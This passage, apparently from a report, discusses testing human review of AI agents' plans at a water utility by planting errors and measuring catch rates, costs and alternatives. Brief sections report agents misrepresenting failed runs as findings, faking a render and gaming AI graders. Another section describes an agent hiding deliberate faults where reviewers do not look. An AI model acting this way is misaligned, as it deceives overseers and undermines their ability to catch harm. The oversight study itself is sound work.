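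Other studies use the AI's own mistakes. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed a problem and in 76% of those where it reported one that wasn't there, although they were much more accurate overall with its help. Natural mistakes are more realistic than planted ones, but researchers can count them only if someone already knows the right answer, and a duty engineer's employer usually doesn't.

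Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents during normal use, citing the research on airports. There seems to be no published study in which an organisation planted errors in agents' plans for months and measured whether its staff caught more real faults as a result. The procedure below is therefore based on the airport and laboratory evidence and a good deal of judgment.

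### A procedure for the control room

The company should base its first faulty plans on its own incidents and near misses, because these show which faults get past its checks. It should then plant errors in every part of the package, since people seem to learn to check only the part they have seen fail.

| Part of the package | Example of a planted error | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | It relies on a valve that a crew closed this morning | A call to the crew |
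| Materials | The commands stop the pumps before they open the second reservoir | Reading the commands in order |
| Justification | The page gives last week's demand as today's | The live flow readings |
| Options | The list leaves out the safest way to supply the district | The engineer's own first view |

In each case the trainer changes the package and leaves the live readings alone. False readings would be dangerous, because the engineer might use them for some other decision. They are also unnecessary. If a crew really has closed a valve today, the trainer can alter a plan so that it depends on that valve, and the crew will answer truthfully when the engineer phones. If no available evidence could expose an error, catching it would depend only on luck.

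The safeguard has to work even if the engineer approves the package. For example, the control system could require a valid code with every set of commands, and planted packages could carry an invalid one. Relying only on the approval screen to block planted packages would be riskier, because a software fault there could send the commands to a real pump. People can also act on a plan outside the control system, for example by sending a crew to a valve, so the company should reveal the test as soon as the engineer decides and suspend testing during emergencies.

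Staff should know that errors are planted, roughly how often, and who sees the results. The screeners at the European airport knew they were being tested this way. But engineers should not know when the next error is coming. If each shift contained exactly one, an engineer who found it at nine in the morning could relax until the evening. Giving every package a one-in-30 chance of being a test avoids this. About a third of shifts would then have no planted error, and some would have two or three. This rate of 3.3% is within the range airports use.

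After deciding, the engineer should first record what they checked and what they found. If the package was a test, the screen should then show the error and the evidence that would have exposed it. The engineer then judges the original version, which might have a fault of its own. If the engineer refused a package that was not a test, the screen should show that it was real, because somebody has to investigate the possible fault. Preparing the errors probably takes the most time. At ten minutes each, 20 errors would take a trainer more than three hours.

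### What a catch rate of 75% means

At one test in 30 packages, an engineer meets about 20 planted errors in 20 shifts. Suppose they stop 15. The catch rate is 75%, but 20 tests leave a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, shows how much. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of tests and z as 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.75 + 0.096) / 1.192 = 0.71

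margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.18

The engineer's true catch rate is therefore likely to be between about 53% and 89%. More tests narrow the range only slowly.

| Planted errors stopped | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 180 of 240 | 75% | 69% to 80% |

An engineer who stops 15 of 20 errors this month and 12 of 20 next month may not have changed. The last row shows the combined result for 12 engineers if each met 20 errors, so the company can learn something useful about the team long before it can compare individuals. If the engineers differed as much as the airport screeners did, a score based on 20 tests would have a reliability of only about 0.3. At one test per shift and 200 shifts a year, an engineer would need six months to reach 100 tests.

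A small sample can still reveal a serious problem. If an engineer stops only two of 20 faulty plans, the confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 3% to 30%, and even 30% would be alarming.

The company also has to account for workload. On the earlier assumptions, an engineer with time for only 14 proper checks in 30 packages would stop 47% of planted errors while doing everything the company had asked. The company should keep the results for proper checks and quick looks separate, because a low rate on quick looks reflects how it divides the work more than how capable the engineer is.

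### False refusals

An engineer can reach a 100% catch rate by refusing every package. The company therefore also needs the *false-refusal rate*, the share of sound packages that the engineer refuses. With both rates, it can distinguish *sensitivity* (how well the engineer tells faulty packages from sound ones) from caution (how readily the engineer refuses when unsure).

Suppose Anna stops 75% of planted errors and refuses 5% of sound packages, while Ben stops 90% and refuses 30%. Ben has the better catch rate. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), converts each rate into its position on a normal curve, written z, and subtracts one from the other:

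d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-refusal rate)

Anna: 0.67 − (−1.64) = 2.3

Ben: 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.8

Anna is better at telling faulty packages from sound ones, and Ben is more inclined to refuse. If Anna became as ready to refuse as Ben, this model predicts that she would stop about 96% of the errors. Ben's caution also leads him to refuse about nine sound packages per shift, compared with one or two for Anna. More practice at finding faults might help Ben, while Anna may only need to hear that the company would prefer a few more refusals.

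False refusals are much easier to count than missed faults. Nearly all ordinary packages are sound, so 600 of them give a good estimate, and somebody investigates each refusal anyway. Only final refusals should count, not holds for a phone call. The log should also record the reason for each refusal. Buser and colleagues could not calculate the screeners' sensitivity because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

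This distinction matters when the company judges whether planted errors are working. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of rarity in terms of such shifts in caution. The bursts of common targets that helped people find more rare ones also made them raise more false alarms. If the engineers' catch rate and false refusals both rise after a year of planted errors, the engineers may simply have become more suspicious.

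### Trust, surveillance and recognising the test

Bainbridge rejected the idea of planted failures in 1983. She wrote that people often suggested artificially raising the rate of signals to keep operators attentive, but that raising the rate of computer failure would be a mistake because the operator would stop trusting the system.

She was right about trust. In the second life-support experiment, a single wrong diagnosis at the start sharply reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. However, their checking did not decline as their trust recovered, and the company needs the checking more than the trust. If one package in 30 were a test, an engineer would on average see 29 others between planted errors, which might be enough for trust to recover each time.

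A planted error also differs from a computer failure because the engineer sees on screen at once that a trainer made it, and so has no reason to blame the agents. Bainbridge did not discuss this difference. The company could also publish the agents' real fault rate, as far as it is known. Whether this would protect trust over several years is unknown. A rising false-refusal rate would be an early sign that Bainbridge's fear was coming true.

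Surveillance is the more difficult objection. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors but acknowledge that using them means monitoring people at work, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate their performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Airport screeners already face consequences for their scores. The European Union requires extra training for those who fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their results.

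The company could show individual results only to the engineer and a trainer, give managers the team's results, and agree in writing that nobody will use the scores for pay or discipline. The statistics support that agreement because airport screeners needed an average of 481 tests for a reliability of 0.9, which would take more than two years to collect at an average of one test per shift. But if an engineer stops only two of 20 faulty plans, the trainer can't keep that confidential while the engineer continues to approve changes to the water supply, so the agreement should state in advance what happens in such cases.

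Engineers might also learn to recognise the tests instead of the faults. Some airport screeners have reported finding threats because the projected images looked artificial, with a bomb lying at an odd angle or seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners 600 projected images to test how much this mattered. About one image in six looked wrong. Objects at odd angles were easier to find, but without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

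Easy bags caused a bigger distortion. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the images in which the system had put a threat into a nearly empty bag or a tray of loose items, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. The water company's trainer might likewise be tempted to use short, simple packages because they are quicker to alter, which would make the engineers' catch rate look better than it is.

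An unusual phrase, an old time stamp or a plan that no longer matches its summary could reveal that a written package is a test. The agents could rewrite the whole package to be consistent with the error, as it would be if they had made the mistake themselves. The trainer could then mix test packages with ordinary ones and ask a colleague to pick out the tests from their appearance alone. If the colleague does better than chance, the tests need more work.

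Airports also run covert tests with real objects. Buser and colleagues advise them to continue these tests, partly because a screener who meets threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no projection. The water company can't send real faulty commands to its pumps, but it can compare its catch rates with the real faults that come to light later. If engineers catch 80% of planted errors but only half of the known real faults, the planted ones are probably too easy.

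## Deciding what to do when human review no longer helps

Suppose the water company aims for a catch rate of 75%, but its engineers stop only 47% of planted errors. At that rate, if 600 packages a month contain six serious faults, about three reach the network. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Those remedies suit an engineer who is tired or out of practice, but not one who had no time to phone the repair crew.

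The company should find the cause, fix it and test again. If the catch rate stays low, the company can narrow what the engineer decides, then replace the review with other safeguards, and finally stop using the agents for that task. In the meantime, it should send anything irreversible to a second engineer.

### Finding and repairing the cause

| Likely cause | What the results look like | First repair |
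|---|---|---|
| Too much work | Engineers catch most errors in proper checks and few in quick looks | Fewer packages or more staff |
| Poor presentation | Engineers have time and pass the tests without the agents, but miss the reading that would have exposed the error | Show the readings, and ask for a first view, before the plan |
| Lost skill | Scores without the agents have fallen below the baseline | Unaided practice |
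| No authority | Engineers noticed the fault but approved the package anyway | Let them refuse without a manager's permission or a penalty |

These causes are easy to confuse because an overloaded engineer also skips readings, which looks like a problem with the screen. The company could halve the load for a few engineers for two weeks before it pays for a redesign. If their catch rate recovers, the screen was probably not the main problem.

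Planting about 60 errors before a repair and 60 after it would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75% in the share that engineers catch. A team of 12 meets 60 planted errors in a week, but one engineer needs about three months. The company should retest everyone, because if it retests only the engineers who scored worst, their average will probably rise by chance even if the repair did nothing.

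### Whether people improve a stronger AI's decisions

Repairs may also fail because the agents have become better at the task than the engineers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI in them is now old. The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

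| People working with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was more accurate than they were, their involvement usually made its results worse. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Showing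 people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the duty engineer does. But most measures of accuracy count every mistake equally. An engineer who wrongly refuses three sound packages and stops one that would have flooded a street lowers accuracy but probably saves the company money. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of the result in any one control room.

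Later results are mixed. In the joint diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone did slightly better than the doctors who used it, and Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed.

The best recent counterexample comes from debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant usually never responds. Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in some 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. In their subsequent experiment with 66 law students, those with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without one. The assistant alone also did better than unaided students, but students who used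 it generally did better still, and they caught most of its mistakes.

The assistant linked each recommendation to highlighted quotes and tables in the court filings, so a student could check it quickly. The biggest gains came on requirements that meant searching many documents. The water company could expect a similar benefit for faults that the package's sources reveal, such as commands in the wrong order. It would get much less help with the closed valve, because no document in the package mentions it.

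### Narrowing what the person decides

If engineers improve some parts of a decision and worsen others, the company can ask them only about the parts they improve. Researchers have rarely tested this. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was small (g = 0.22) and could easily be due to chance.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, derive a rule for choosing which factors to ask a person about. In its simplest form, it is:

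value of asking = (effect of the person's judgment on the outcome)² × (variation in that judgment that the AI's assessment does not predict)

By this rule, a large error may not need human review if it is predictable. If the agents overestimate demand by 10% every night, the company can correct for that without asking anyone. But if the agents report every valve as open and crews sometimes find one closed, the company can't tell from the report which valve to doubt. Asking someone is then worthwhile if the plan depends on the valve.

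Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference, dividing each review into ten aspects, such as originality and rigour. With the AI's assessment of all ten aspects and human judgments of only three, they could predict a paper's average score almost as well as with human judgments of all ten. Their predictions were substantially worse when they instead chose the most important aspects, or those on which people and the AI disagreed most. The test was retrospective, using human judgments that a language model extracted from existing reviews, and the researchers warn that results would probably be worse in real use. Predicting an average score is also easier than catching a rare fault.

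The water company might ask the engineer only what the crews know and who would lose water if the plan failed. Software would have to check everything else. If the engineer needed ten minutes per package, all 30 would take 300 of the 360 available minutes.

### What a month of review is worth

Whether to keep the review depends partly on what it saves. Suppose that engineers catch 75% of the six serious faults in 600 packages, that each catch saves $100,000, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of sound packages at $2,000 each:

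savings = 6 × 75% × $100,000 = $450,000 a month

wrong refusals = 594 × 3% × $2,000 = about $36,000 a month

Staff time costs little compared with what the review gains. On the earlier assumptions, a 75% catch rate takes about 24 proper checks per shift, or ten hours of work. At $100 an hour, that is $20,000 over 20 shifts. Practice for two engineers and a trainer's time for planting errors add about $2,000. The review still gains the company about $392,000 a month. Raising the catch rate from 47% to 75% accounts for about $166,000 of that, so the company can afford to spend a good deal on repairing the review.

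If the agents improved until only one package in 10,000 had a serious fault, the engineers would save only $4,500 a month, while their wrong refusals would still cost $36,000. The review would then pay for itself only if each fault caused at least $800,000 of damage, or about $1.3 million with the costs of staff and practice included. If each fault still cost $100,000, the review would stop paying for itself once faults became rarer than about one in 780 packages.

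Even these figures probably overstate the value of the review. At one fault in 10,000, the engineers would see a real fault about every 17 months, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The company could reduce the cost by making fewer wrong refusals. Halving them would lower the $800,000 threshold to $400,000.

Before it drops the review, the company also has to know that the fault rate is that low. If careful checks find no serious fault in 6,000 packages, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 2,000. The company would need about 30,000 packages without a serious fault, or 50 months' worth, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. A new version of the agents could also make different mistakes, and the old packages would then be poor evidence of its fault rate.

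### Reasons that do not fit the calculation

Disasters could change the result. If 3% of serious faults caused a contamination costing $50 million and the rest cost $100,000 each, the average would be about $1.6 million, and the review would be worth its cost even at one fault in 10,000 packages. But at that rate the company would see one such disaster in about 333,000 packages, or 46 years, so it can't estimate the 3% from its own records. For changes that could poison people, keeping a proper check seems wiser than relying on a guess about how rare the disaster is.

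Some choices depend on values as well as facts. The plan that used the western main would have left 400 homes with low pressure to spare the district a small risk of something worse. A better forecast can't settle whether that is fair to those households. But a person doesn't have to decide that 600 times a month. The company's board could limit how often any street has low pressure, and the engineers could decide the cases the limit doesn't cover.

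People may also accept a decision more readily if they can complain to somebody who understands it and can reverse it. This is a good reason to keep an engineer who can change the plan, but not somebody who signs everything. The law may require human oversight regardless of the calculation.

Deliberate faults are harder to assess. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide a fault there. A 75% catch rate on planted mistakes would then be weak evidence that reviewers can catch deliberate faults, because a trainer spreads planted mistakes across the whole package, while such an agent would put its faults where reviewers don't look. The company can make its checks less predictable by picking packages at random and comparing them with information the agents can't see. A 5% sample has a 5% chance of including a sabotaged package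 if there is only one, but a 64% chance of including at least one if there are 20. This supports keeping some human inspection permanently, even for tasks where a full review is no longer worthwhile.

### Whether better AI will make review unnecessary

Some people expect human oversight to become obsolete as AI becomes better *aligned*, meaning it more reliably does what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also think some failures will always remain, because AI agents work for people whose needs conflict.

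The claim can be right about a particular task even if the agents make mistakes. On the figures above, a fault rate of one in 1,000 would be low enough to stop reviewing ordinary packages. Continuing to review them would take time the engineers could spend on riskier ones.

But alignment is about what the agents are trying to do, and agents with good intentions can still act on a bad log. The agents that relied on the closed valve were trying to keep the pressure up. An aligned agent might be more willing to admit that it was unsure about the valve, which would help, but it would first need a reason to be unsure.

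Tests by Epoch AI on its own staff's work suggest that organisations will be able to drop review of some tasks long before others. The October test gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

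The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who saw only its conclusions could easily have believed it. But Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

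In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including these two newer ones, still fell short of the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The scores come from research tasks, so they don't measure how often an agent would misjudge a pumping-station shutdown. They do suggest that a company should decide task by task, and that a model's high rank on general benchmarks is weak evidence of how well it will do any one task.

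The answer may soon change. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out about eight months earlier. The water company should probably repeat its calculation at least twice a year and after every major change to the agents.

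### Replacing the review with other safeguards

If engineers add little, another AI might do the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer's for 48.6% of the papers, and the lowest-rated one's for 73.4%. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than people did, but more of their points were wrong. A water company that used such a reviewer might catch more faults but also reject more sound packages.

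AI reviewers may also share the weaknesses of the agents they check. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the freelance tests, in which a second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would. GPT-5.5 still delivered a faked picture, supposedly rendered from a 3D model, and the only way to catch it was to open the model and inspect its geometry. Hong also found that AI models preferred their own output to better human work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but it is a reason not to rely on a grader's approval alone.

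Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less than it seems to. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if 5% of faults come from errors in a log that all three rely on, at least 50 in 1,000 get through.

The company could also limit the damage from a bad plan that nobody has spotted. For the pumping-station shutdown, the control system could open the supply from the second reservoir, slow the pumps slightly and watch the pressure in the district for ten minutes. If the pressure fell too far, the system would return the pumps to their earlier speed. The pressure drop would reveal the closed valve even if the engineer, the agents and the log were all wrong about it.

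Carrying out a plan in stages works only if the company can undo each stage before it does harm, so it would suit most pump changes but not chemical dosing. Staging would also reduce the value of human review. If staging stopped 60% of the six faults each month and engineers caught 75% of the rest, their review would save $180,000 a month instead of $450,000. That is still well above what the review costs, so the company would have good reason to keep both staging and review until the agents improved.

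### Stopping the use of AI for a task

Some tasks may remain where mistakes are disastrous and irreversible, and engineers rarely catch them. The obvious response is to stop using the agents for those tasks, but a rule requiring human approval can make people less likely to do so.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policies and concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight therefore makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and shifts the blame to its operator when it fails. Green argues that institutions should justify using an algorithm at all, instead of relying on an operator to correct it, and should improve or abandon one that isn't good enough. The argument is still relevant because keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default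 safeguard in US rules for AI in government (Spatola, 2026, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*).

The best argument for keeping a human review requirement is that oversight sometimes works, and removing the requirement might remove the person but leave the flawed algorithm in place. Green discusses staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, but treats such results as an upper bound on what oversight can achieve. An organisation can test whether its own oversight works by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch. A rule that required a measured catch rate would be much harder to use as cover for a flawed algorithm than one that required only a signature.

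Green's argument still applies if the company measures a low catch rate and keeps using the agents anyway, which is tempting once it has paid for them. The company could reduce that temptation by writing down in advance the catch rate below which it would withdraw the agents from each task, and by sending the results to someone outside the control room. For changes that could cut off a hospital, for example, it might require a catch rate of 90% and withdraw the agents if the rate was still lower after two rounds of repairs.

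Withdrawing the agents from one task needn't add much work. If five packages a month affected the hospital's supply and each took 45 minutes to plan by hand, the planning would take less than four hours a month. The engineers would make mistakes too, so a colleague should check these plans, and the agents could still look for errors afterwards. But the company can do this only while it employs people who know how to plan these changes by hand, which is another reason to include rare and dangerous jobs in the engineers' practice.
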